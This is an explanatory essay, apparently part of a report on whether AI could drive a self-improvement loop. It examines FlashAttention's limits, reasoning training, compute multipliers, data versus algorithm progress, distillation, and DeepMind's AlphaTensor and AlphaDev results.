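Once a transformer can process 65,536 pixels, making it faster gives it a new ability only if it crosses another threshold. The next ability might require twice the length, which would take a fourfold speedup because attention's running time grows quadratically with length. Even the generous 40-fold limit on throughput gains from the earlier calculation would extend the length only 6.3-fold, or fewer than three doublings.

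No one can repeat FlashAttention's largest saving. Its memory use already grows only in proportion to sequence length, as do the inputs and outputs themselves, so exact attention cannot do fundamentally better. Dao and colleagues also prove that no exact method can improve on the growth rate of FlashAttention's memory traffic across all sizes of fast memory. Methods that skip or compress some of the comparisons can save more, but they change the result, so someone has to check whether the model still learns as well.

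New chips create room for new speedups. Nvidia's Blackwell chips double the rate of matrix multiplication, but the units that compute exponentials for the softmax have not sped up as much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this moved the bottleneck, so engineers had to redesign the kernel as FlashAttention-4. An improvement loop running on fixed hardware would not get new problems of this kind to fix.

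Recent speedups on the same chip are much smaller than the original FlashAttention's. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, report an average speedup of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 across 24 test cases, with one group of cases 1.5% slower. Where attention dominates the running time, a 7.3% speedup allows texts only 3.6% longer in the same time. AI systems such as AlphaEvolve have also sped up FlashAttention code, and the same limits apply to their speedups.

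Crossing a single threshold could still matter to a loop if it removed the main obstacle to progress. In the earlier invented example, progress did not accelerate because capability helped research only half as much as it might have. Suppose this was because AI researchers could not process all of a project's code and results at once. A kernel that made longer texts practical to process could then double how much capability helped research, and progress would start to accelerate. Sustaining that acceleration would require better learning, because the kernel could remove the obstacle only once. We don't know whether longer texts help research this much. The FlashAttention experiments measured their effect on perplexity, document classification and path-finding, which are poor guides to how well an AI does research.

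## Reasoning training and the limits of effective compute

Before answering a question, reasoning models write out their working, which can run to thousands of tokens. OpenAI released the first of them, o1, in 2024, and it did far better in mathematics and science than earlier models without a much larger training run. Forecasters often convert such an improvement into effective compute, as they would for a new architecture. But if every gain can be converted this way, compute-efficiency gains and capability-ceiling gains may differ only in size.

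### Training on answers that a program can check

Reasoning training starts with an ordinary language model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program rewards the ones that reach the right answer. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the better attempts and less likely to produce the worse ones. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of copying examples.

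The Chinese company DeepSeek used a version called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its weight in training is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If checking a result or starting again leads to more right answers, the model learns to do that more often, without anyone having to show it how to reason.

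DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason from rewards for correct answers and proper formatting alone, according to a later update of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. The developers therefore trained the full R1 on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning before applying reinforcement learning. Next they had the model write many answers, kept the best, and trained it on about 800,000 samples that combined these answers with other text. A last round of reinforcement learning made it more helpful and less harmful.

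If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries would find a right answer in only 1.6% of groups of 16. The method therefore works only on models that are already fairly capable. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that using it on GPT-2 would plausibly have been a waste of time.

### What reasoning training changed

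Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's models without reasoning training, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Reasoning models like o1 probably took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

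Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and estimated a gain of between 1-fold and 100-fold, with a central estimate of about tenfold. The comparison assumes that the newer model is essentially the older one with reasoning training, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, Epoch AI could also separate the effect of the training from the effect of longer thinking. Each contributed about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain would consist of a roughly 3.2-fold gain from each, multiplied together.

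Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended thinking multiplies that by another 10 to 20, so one answer can take 20 to 60 times as many tokens as the predecessor's.

The benefits also vary by task. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models were barely better at guessing where someone took a photo or at writing fiction, but much better at competition mathematics. Epoch AI suspects that tasks with easily checked answers benefit most, partly because companies can train on them directly.

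Progress also seems to have sped up since these models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a one-off jump on three of four measures, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. The fourth measure, based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. At about the same time, companies began using more compute per answer and more reinforcement learning, so these data cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training.

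### One price for every improvement

Converting improvements into equivalent training compute gives a common unit for gains that are otherwise hard to compare, such as ten more points on a maths test and a 10% lower perplexity. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* does this for methods that improve a finished model, using published results from 2023 and earlier. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model selected the most promising one. The pair beat a single model with 175 billion parameters, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train.

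| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 |
| Choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 200 |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 1 |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science and engineering, over 67 in maths | 1 |
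| InstructGPT (training on human instructions and preferences) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 1 |

Most of the methods gave more than a fivefold gain, and the extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original run. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in the individual figures because they ran no experiments of their own, but they trust the overall pattern.

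Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses a similar unit, the "compute multiplier", in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. With a multiplier of 2, a company can build a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million. He writes that leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and very occasionally 10. In early 2025 he guessed that their combined effect was about fourfold a year.

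A commenter on Byrnes's post argues for including reasoning training in this accounting. A small model with the training can match a much larger one without it, so the training saves compute like any other improvement. Counting only raw compute would also be misleading. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

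By this measure, reasoning training improved compute efficiency on GPQA Diamond. If training budgets keep growing 4.5-fold a year, a company using the old method could close a ninefold gap in about a year and a half.

### Where the conversion breaks down

A single multiplier can be very misleading when the gain depends on the task. InstructGPT's gain was in the thousands on one kind of test and absent on many others, so its average gain depends almost entirely on which tests are included. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the largest thinking budget, gained four times as much on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond.

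The multiplier also depends on where a model sits on the curve. Part of this is the scale-dependence that separated transformers from LSTMs, but test scores add a further problem because they cannot exceed 100%. Take an invented test on which the old method scores 50%, and suppose that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e$, or 2.72. To reach a score $p$, the old method would need

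$$\text{gain} = 10^{\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)}$$

times as much compute. That is 10-fold for a score of 73%, about 880-fold for 95% and 39,000-fold for 99%. A new method that scores 99% instead of 95% would appear 45 times as valuable, although it corrects only four more answers in a hundred. If the old method in fact levels off at 90%, no amount of compute would take it to 95%, and the gain is undefined.

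Data near the middle of the curve may not show such a plateau. An analyst could then fit a curve that rises to 100% and report a gain of 880, when in fact the old method would never catch up. Epoch AI also warns that very large gains can imply a "purely fictional hypothetical" training run, because there isn't enough text for it. Synthetic data could make up the shortfall, but would probably change how performance grows with compute.

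An improvement can't be measured in equivalent compute on some tasks because the original model cannot do them at all. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues give no figure for many programs that turn a language model into an agent, for example to play Minecraft or plan chemical syntheses. The commenter who wants to include reasoning training also credits it with advanced mathematics and programming that were far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. If that is right, expressing the gain from reasoning training in terms of GPT-3's compute means little on those tasks.

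Amodei does not list reasoning training among his multipliers. He calls it "shifting the paradigm" because it adds a second kind of training that companies can scale up separately. In early 2025 they were spending so little on this stage that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. A fixed multiplier on the first stage cannot describe the gains from the second, which grow at their own rate and perhaps level off at their own point.

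### Counting the same gain twice

Amodei's multipliers include ways to run a model more efficiently on its chips. Byrnes suspects that including them makes the fourfold rate too high because some gains are counted twice. In his example, a company buys more chips, and its engineers then bring utilization back from 40% to 60%.

The best reply is that the repair did increase the cluster's output 1.5-fold. Suppose the company doubled its chips. At 40% utilization, the larger cluster does only 1.33 times as much work as the old one, and the repair raises this to 2. An accountant can credit the engineers and record 1.33 times 1.5, or record a doubling of compute at constant utilization, and get 2 either way. Multiplying the doubling by 1.5 to get 3 would count the repair twice.

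So Amodei's figure can be correct as a measure of what a dollar buys. He states his example in dollars and writes that new hardware has the same effect as a better method. A forecaster should therefore multiply his rate by the growth in spending, because multiplying it by the growth in operations would count cheaper hardware and higher utilization twice.

Byrnes also finds the total implausible, since a fourfold gain every year for seven years comes to about 16,000-fold. Commenters answer that Amodei was describing today's rate, and Amodei cites a rate of only 1.68-fold a year from a 2020 paper. If the rate had risen steadily from 1.68 to 4 over seven years, the total would be about 800-fold. Byrnes thinks this reading is too generous, because several of the tenfold multipliers that Amodei mentions would multiply to more than 800-fold. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because Anthropic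 has not published a list of its multipliers.

### Better data or better algorithms?

Training data is the hardest part of this accounting. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 that performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, although their architecture and training setup are practically the same. He attributes the difference mostly to Qwen3's larger dataset, which was much closer to the tasks used to test the models. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data to AI companies, each had revenue of around $1 billion when he wrote.

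Millidge argues that Qwen3 was trained to do well on benchmarks from the start, while Llama 2 was trained on mostly random web pages. Llama 2 probably retains more information about things like obscure forum posts from 2008, which benchmarks don't cover. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from changes in what models learn rather than how efficiently they learn it. Millidge admits that he is arguing from experience, and he names reasoning training as a major exception, though it also depends on data.

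He proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data to see which change helps more. Patel and Han ran a version of this test in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained them with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain.

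These two gains would multiply to 44-fold, but the measured gain from using both was only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Compute multipliers can overlap even when, as Patel and Han found, improvements in data and design add to the test score almost independently.

The result also depends on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a later dataset that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than models trained on a 2019 collection of web pages, probably because little of that material helps with general multiple-choice questions. Larger models may benefit less from careful filtering because they can also learn from poorer text. The experiment also showed little benefit from model designs that prevent large training runs from failing, since small runs seldom fail in those ways.

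Epoch AI's newsletter accepts much of Millidge's argument. Its guess is that software improves about tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, would be a million times as efficient. The two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain that, so the newsletter suggests that most of the improvement came from better data, with help from gains that grow with scale. But it leaves open whether these fully explain the improvement. Some studies tried to exclude synthetic data and models trained on other models' output, and still found very rapid progress.

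Byrnes adds that better data cannot explain much of the eight-month halving time found by Ho and colleagues, which is based on loss, a measure of how well models predict text. Millidge's argument is therefore stronger for benchmark scores than for loss.

The cause of even a clear difference between two models can be hard to identify. One commenter on Byrnes's post points out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter attributes this to a hidden improvement in algorithms, but Byrnes replies that Gopher's dataset had about 20 times as much text from books.

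Synthetic data, which AI systems generate, makes the division even harder. The commenter who would include reasoning training counts synthetic data as algorithmic progress and cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. All its training data came from its own games, so better data and a better algorithm were the same thing. Reasoning training also produces its own data, although people or other programs usually have to supply the problems.

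### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation is a common way to get better data from AI. A small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) trained a student with 40% fewer parameters than its teacher, BERT. The student kept 97% of BERT's score on a set of language tests (77.0 against 79.5) and ran 60% faster.

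In ordinary training, a model that has to fill the gap in "a cup of ___" learns only which word the writer used. A teacher might give "tea" a probability of 50%, "coffee" 40% and "cement" almost nothing, so the student also learns that coffee would have fitted. The student minimizes

$$-\sum_i t_i \log s_i$$

where $t_i$ is the teacher's probability for word $i$ and $s_i$ is the student's. Sanh and colleagues also copied every second layer of the teacher into the student as a starting point. Without this, the score fell by 3.7 points.

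Epoch AI's newsletter cites a claim that DistilBERT needed only 3% of the compute used to train BERT. That seems to be a mistake, because the figure matches a comparison with a different model, RoBERTa. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 8 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours, and compared this with 24,576 chip-hours for RoBERTa, a ratio of 2.9%.

The usual accounting also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, as the newsletter acknowledges. If a teacher takes 100 units of compute and an equally good student takes 3, the first student requires 103 units in all, though it looks 33 times as efficient as the teacher when only its own training is counted. Training a student this way saves compute only for someone who needs many students or already has the teacher.

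Distillation therefore helps companies catch up more than it helps them move ahead. The newsletter explains that if nobody has trained a model with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, a student model can reach the level of a $10^{25}$ FLOP model with less compute, but imitation alone won't take it further. This is one reason to be careful when interpreting very high rates of progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls, so a 60-fold yearly fall doesn't mean that the best models improve at the same rate.

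Student models keep improving as their teachers improve. Byrnes imagines one company distilling an older Claude model into a 100-billion-parameter student, and another distilling a newer Claude model into a 40-billion-parameter student that performs equally well. The smaller student is cheaper to run, but the progress came from the newer teacher.

A model can surpass its teacher if the training adds something the teacher lacks, such as a way to check answers. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 25% of its attempts. With 16 independent attempts, it will find at least one right answer 99% of the time. A checker can pick out that answer, and training on many such answers can make the model more likely to succeed on the first attempt. DeepSeek used this kind of selection in one stage of R1's training.

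DeepSeek's models also show how such gains can build on each other. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from an early version of R1, which DeepSeek built on the older V2.5. DeepSeek then built the final R1 on V3, so one reasoning model helped improve the base for the next. People designed this process, and there is no public estimate of how much the early R1 contributed.

Selection works only if the model sometimes generates a right answer, and it works poorly where checking is unreliable. Within those limits, an AI can use its own output to improve. Distillation can then transfer the gains to a smaller model that needs little enough compute for wide use.

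### Using multipliers to forecast a loop

Effective compute is useful for comparing companies' recent progress, or for estimating how soon a rival with fewer chips could match a particular model. A self-improvement loop also depends on whether each gain can be followed by more. If one company raises utilization from 40% to 100% and another finds a training method that is 2.5 times as efficient, their effective compute rises equally. But the first company cannot raise utilization any further, while the second may find further improvements.

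A multiplier based only on training can also overstate what a loop gains on fixed chips. If each AI researcher writes 30 times as many tokens to do a task, the same chips can run only a thirtieth as many of them at once. The loop may still benefit if these researchers solve problems that no number of their predecessors could, but a tenfold gain on science questions doesn't show whether they can. Distilling the results of long reasoning into a model that thinks more briefly could recover some of the lost capacity.

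The multiplier also does not distinguish gains that AI can repeat from those that need more outside help. Companies pay doctors, scientists and programmers to write problems and example answers, and the resulting improvement counts the same as one that an AI found alone. A loop that depended on buying more human expertise every year would not be self-sustaining. Millidge thinks the need for so much expert work is a sign that current models still lack a core ability to learn, so he expects human-level AI somewhat later.

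AI could take over some of this work. Patel and Han report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested automated researchers could improve datasets by testing many versions and keeping the best. However, most of the datasets Patel and Han studied were selected from the same pool of web pages, and filtering a fixed pool can bring only limited gains. Epoch AI's newsletter raises the possibility that AI systems could keep building better training environments for their successors, but its author doesn't know how far this loop could go.

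## AlphaTensor and AlphaDev

People came up with FlashAttention, Muon and reasoning training, but in 2022 and 2023 two of DeepMind's AI systems found new algorithms themselves. AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, and AlphaDev searched for shorter programs to sort a few numbers. Training a neural network consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so AlphaTensor in particular seemed to offer a way for AI to reduce the compute needed to train AI.

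### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To get one entry in the product of two 2×2 matrices, the usual method multiplies the two numbers in a row of the first matrix by the two numbers in a column of the second and adds the results. There are four entries, so this takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

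$$
\begin{aligned}
m_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & m_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
m_2 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & m_6 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
m_3 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & m_7 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\
m_4 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})
\end{aligned}
$$

$$
\begin{aligned}
c_{11} &= m_1+m_4-m_5+m_7 & c_{12} &= m_3+m_5\\
c_{21} &= m_2+m_4 & c_{22} &= m_1-m_2+m_3+m_6
\end{aligned}
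$$

Suppose the rows of the first matrix are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and those of the second are (5, 6) and (7, 8). The seven products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30. The top left entry is 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, the same as the usual 1×5 + 2×7.

Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions where the usual one needs 4, so saving one multiplication isn't worthwhile when the entries are single numbers. But the formulas always keep $a$ before $b$ in a product, so each letter can also stand for a block of a larger matrix. Multiplying two blocks with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications, while adding them takes a million additions, so avoiding one block multiplication can save more work than many extra block additions create.

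A program can apply the same trick inside each block. Each halving of the block size then increases the number of multiplications by a factor of 7 instead of 8, so the total for $N \times N$ matrices grows as $N^{\log_2 7}$, or about $N^{2.807}$, instead of $N^3$. For 4×4 matrices, two rounds of halving require $7 \times 7 = 49$ multiplications instead of 64.

### A game of cancelling patterns

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for these algorithms into a game. They started from a tensor, a three-dimensional table of numbers, that describes how to compute the matrix product $C = AB$. For 2×2 matrices, the tensor measures 4×4×4. Each position corresponds to one entry of $A$, one of $B$ and one of $C$. It holds a 1 if the product of the entries of $A$ and $B$ is a term in the entry of $C$,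 and a 0 otherwise. The tensor has eight ones, one for each multiplication in the usual method.

Each multiplication in a cleverer method puts a whole pattern of numbers into the table. Strassen's $m_1$ multiplies $a_{11}+a_{22}$ by $b_{11}+b_{22}$ and contributes to both $c_{11}$ and $c_{22}$, so its pattern has 2×2×2 = 8 ones. Only two of them belong in the answer. The other six multiplications have to cancel the unwanted ones and supply whatever is missing. In general, a method with $R$ multiplications is a way of writing the table as a sum of $R$ patterns:

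$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u^{(r)} \otimes v^{(r)} \otimes w^{(r)}$$

Here $u$ lists the coefficient of each entry of $A$ in a multiplication, $v$ does the same for $B$, and $w$ lists which entries of $C$ the product contributes to. Finding the smallest possible $R$ is so hard that nobody knows it even for 3×3 matrices.

The game begins with the full table. On each move the player chooses $u$, $v$ and $w$, usually from whole numbers between −2 and 2, and subtracts the resulting pattern from the table. The player loses a point for each move. When only zeros are left, the moves add up to a correct method that uses one multiplication per move. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* compares this to a Rubik's Cube, which has 18 possible moves at each step, while the matrix game can have more than $10^{12}$.

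AlphaTensor is a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how many more moves the game will need, and a search procedure tries the promising ones. The network learns from the finished games. According to Google DeepMind (2022), the system began with no knowledge of existing matrix multiplication algorithms and rediscovered Strassen's.

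Breaking up a table is hard, but adding random patterns together easily produces a table with a known solution. The researchers generated five million of these tables to help train AlphaTensor. With this training, its best method for multiplying 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic used 49 multiplications, compared with 64 without it, which is the same number as the usual method.

### The value of saving two multiplications

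AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices using 47 multiplications. It works in mod-2 arithmetic, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. The previous record in this arithmetic was 49, set by Strassen's algorithm about 50 years earlier. Training on other matrix sizes seems to have been essential, since a system trained only on 4×4 matrices never got below 49.

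A single use of the method saves 2 multiplications in 49, or about 4%. But a program can also apply it to blocks, and to blocks within those blocks, so the saving compounds. The exponent falls from

$$\log_4 49 = 2.807 \quad \text{to} \quad \log_4 47 = 2.777$$

and the advantage over Strassen's method is $(49/47)^k$ for matrices with $4^k$ rows. In theory, then, the gain has no upper limit. It grows slowly, though:

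| Rows | Levels of splitting | Strassen's multiplications, relative to the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 4,096 | 6 | 1.28 |
| 16,384 | 7 | 1.34 |
| About 1 million | 10 | 1.52 |

Matrices would need about ten billion rows for a twofold advantage. Even the figures in the table are too high for real programs, because they assume that the splitting continues down to single numbers. Splitting that far is wasteful because of the extra additions, so a practical program splits once or twice and multiplies the remaining blocks in the usual way. This saves 4% or 8%, whatever the size of the matrices.

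Shortcuts of this kind reduce the number of operations instead of keeping the chip busier, so they don't have the same ceiling as better utilization. The exponent can't fall below 2, because the product has $N^2$ entries to write down, but that is still well below 2.8. Mathematicians had already proved an exponent of about 2.373 before AlphaTensor. At 8,192 rows, lowering the exponent from 2.807 to 2.373 would cut the number of operations by a factor of 50 if nothing else changed. But Fawzi and colleagues note that the methods behind that exponent become worthwhile only for astronomically large matrices.

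Neural networks can't use the 47-multiplication method because they add up many weighted inputs, and the size of the total matters. Mod-2 arithmetic records only whether a total is odd or even, so 2, 4 and 100 would all become 0. The method also relies on mod-2 arithmetic to cancel unwanted terms, because adding a term twice removes it. In ordinary arithmetic, one copy would need a minus sign. Fawzi and colleagues used a logic-solving program to prove that no choice of signs would make their 47-multiplication methods work for ordinary numbers.

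For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor only matched Strassen's 49 multiplications on 4×4 matrices, but it set records at other sizes. For example, it multiplied a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one with 76 multiplications instead of 80. Shmuel Winograd already had a 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices, but it requires that $ab = ba$, which isn't generally true for matrix blocks (cp4space, 2022). DeepMind's AlphaEvolve later found a 48-multiplication method for complex numbers that does work for blocks.

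### Speedups on real chips

In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded AlphaTensor for reducing running time as well as the number of multiplications. After each successful game, a program measured how fast the new method multiplied two matrices with 8,192 rows. The method divided each matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks and used standard software to multiply the blocks.

On an Nvidia V100 chip, the result was 8.5% faster than the usual method, according to *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*. Strassen's method applied twice was about 4% faster. On Google's TPU v2, the gains over the usual method were somewhat larger:

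| Rows | Strassen applied twice | AlphaTensor, tuned for 8,192 rows | AlphaTensor, tuned for 16,384 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 6.6% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| 16,384 | 7.2% | 11.2% | 13.5% |
| 20,480 | 8.4% | 13.9% | 15.8% |

These tuned methods use 49 multiplications, so the 47-multiplication result played no part in the speedups. They need more additions than Strassen's method but run faster because the compiler can merge many of those additions into other steps. The speedups therefore depend on the hardware, and methods tuned for one chip did worse on the other.

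If multiplications took all the computing time, reducing them from 64 to 49 would make the calculation 31% faster. Additions and data movement cancel most of that potential gain. The measurements also leave out the time to split the matrices into blocks and reassemble the result, which Fawzi and colleagues argue would be negligible with custom code.

### Rounding errors and expensive additions

AI chips round their numbers, and methods like Strassen's are more sensitive to rounding than the usual one. Take a chip that keeps three significant digits. The first matrix has 1 and 1,000 on its diagonal, the second has 1 and 1, and all other entries are 0. The top left entry of the product should be 1. Strassen's first product is $(1 + 1{,}000) \times (1 + 1)$, or 2,002, but the chip rounds 1,001 to 1,000 and gets 2,000. The rest of the formula gives

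$$2{,}000 - 1{,}000 - 1 - 1{,}000 = -1$$

so even the sign is wrong. The usual method never mixes the 1,000 into this entry and gets exactly 1.

The example is extreme, but bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, keeps only two to three significant digits. On one standard measure of possible rounding error, where lower is better, Strassen's method applied twice scores 144, and AlphaTensor's 49-multiplication methods range from 136 to 1,046. Some networks might tolerate the extra error, since training already works despite a lot of rounding, but Fawzi and colleagues report no training run that tests this.

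Newer chips also make it less attractive to replace multiplications with additions. They have special units that multiply small matrices quickly in the usual way, while the speed of adding two large matrices depends on how fast the chip can read and write memory. DeepMind ran its test on a V100 with 32-bit numbers. At that chip's advertised speeds, multiplying two blocks with 2,048 rows takes about 1.1 milliseconds, and adding them takes about 5% as long. On the newer H100 with 16-bit numbers, the multiplication takes 17 microseconds, and the addition takes over 40% as long.

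One step of Strassen's method saves one block multiplication and needs 18 block additions. If a program performs each addition separately, the step starts to save time once the matrices have roughly 4,000 rows on the V100 and 32,000 on the H100. For comparison, the main weight matrices of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, measure 12,288 along their shorter side. Merging the additions into other steps lowers both thresholds, but someone has to write code that does this without slowing down the multiplication units.

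### Sorting as a game

AlphaDev worked at a lower level than AlphaTensor, on the individual instructions a processor carries out. A typical instruction copies a number from one place to another or compares two numbers. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used AlphaDev to look for better ways to sort three, four or five items. These short sorts matter because programs usually sort a long list by breaking it into smaller and smaller pieces, then sorting the smallest pieces with a special routine.

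AlphaDev plays a game called AssemblyGame, in which it starts with an empty program and adds one instruction per move. After each move, the game runs the program on a set of test lists and compares the output with the correctly sorted lists. The reward depends on correctness and on either the program's length or its running time. One wrong instruction can make the whole program incorrect. Like AlphaTensor, AlphaDev combines a neural network with AlphaZero's search. It also learned to predict running times, so it had to measure them for fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

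| Task | Instructions in the best human program | Instructions in AlphaDev's program |
|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 items | 18 | 17 |
| Sort exactly 4 items | 28 | 28 |
| Sort exactly 5 items | 46 | 42 |
| Sort up to 5 items | 115 | 63 |

AlphaDev's program for sorting three items is one instruction shorter than the human-written one. The human-written program reads three numbers, compares and, if necessary, swaps three pairs, and writes the numbers back. Each comparison takes four instructions, one of which makes a temporary copy, so the total is 3 + 12 + 3 = 18. *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (Justine, 2023) shows that the program works just as well without the last of the three copies.

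A related optimization uses an ordering the program has already established. Once the program has sorted $B$ and $C$ so that $B \le C$, it can find the smallest of all three numbers by computing only $\min(A, B)$. Mankowitz and colleagues call this the swap move and found that it removes one instruction each time it applies.

A program with fewer instructions isn't always much faster. When AlphaDev optimized for running time instead of length, its program for sorting up to five items took only about 6% less time than the human one. AlphaDev did better at decoding numbers in a data format that Google uses, where its program was about three times as fast as the human one.

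### From 70% to 1.7%

The researchers translated AlphaDev's programs for three, four and five items into C++, and the maintainers of LLVM's libc++, a widely used standard library, accepted them. These were the first changes to that part of the library in over a decade. Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that computers run the routines trillions of times a day.

AlphaDev's sorting code was up to 70% faster than the old library code for lists of five items, but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. A program sorting a long list spends most of its time splitting it up, a step AlphaDev didn't change.

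The 70% figure also overstates how much of the gain came from new ideas. The old library code used branches, which make the processor guess how a comparison will turn out. AlphaDev's programs avoid branches, but so do the human programs in the table. For five items, the version added to the library has 43 instructions, only three fewer than the best human program. Most of the 70% therefore probably came from replacing branches, which human programmers already knew how to do.

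Results also depend on the surrounding program. When Justine added the short sorts to a simple sorting program, its speed fell from 275 to 255 megabytes a second. Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) had more success in *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks*, making quicksort, a standard sorting method, 1.5 times as fast on lists that were already in order.

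### Could something simpler have found it?

Shortly after the paper appeared, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, claimed on Twitter that GPT-4 could find the same saving for three items. He gave it the existing program, and it identified the unnecessary copy. The demonstration was informal, and spotting a useless instruction in a finished program is easier than writing the program from scratch, as AlphaDev did.

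Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind compared AlphaDev with a second system they built, which makes random changes to a program and tends to keep the ones that help. When the second system started from a good human program, it matched AlphaDev on all three fixed-length sorts that went into the library, and used less computation. Without a human program to start from, it failed to find the best solutions.

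AlphaDev had a clearer advantage on lists of varying length. The human program for up to four items checks the length and runs a separate routine for each case. AlphaDev's program sorts the first three items and, if there is a fourth, puts it in the right place. The rival system found slower programs on these tasks even when it started from human code.

With the instructions that AlphaDev could use, the shortest program for sorting three items has 17 instructions. The researchers confirmed this by ruling out every shorter program in a search covering about $10^{32}$ possibilities. Mimicry's *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* describes a nine-instruction sort for three items that uses other instructions, which process several numbers at once. It reports that this sort takes 13–41% less time on most of the processors tested and 9% more on one.

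### What AI training gained

Both systems produced throughput gains, because the sorted list is identical and the matrix product is the same apart from rounding.

AlphaTensor's gain could still have been useful. If the hypothetical 29-day training run spent all its time on large matrix multiplications, and each ran 10.3% faster, it would finish in about 26 days. AlphaTensor's own neural network also depends on matrix multiplication, so the same speedup would have shortened its successor's training. But the measurements come from chips now several generations old, and Fawzi and colleagues report testing only single operations. Communications of the ACM described the results as "more theoretical than practical at this point".

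AlphaDev's programs reached millions of users, but they sort lists on ordinary processors, while AI chips do most of the computation in training. If sorting long lists took up 1% of the 29-day run, sorting them 1.7% faster would save about seven minutes. The later work by Aly and colleagues and by mimicry also concerns sorting, so it doesn't change this estimate much. The faster decoding of Google's data format might help a training program that spends a lot of time loading data, but Mankowitz and colleagues don't report using it for that.

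## AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

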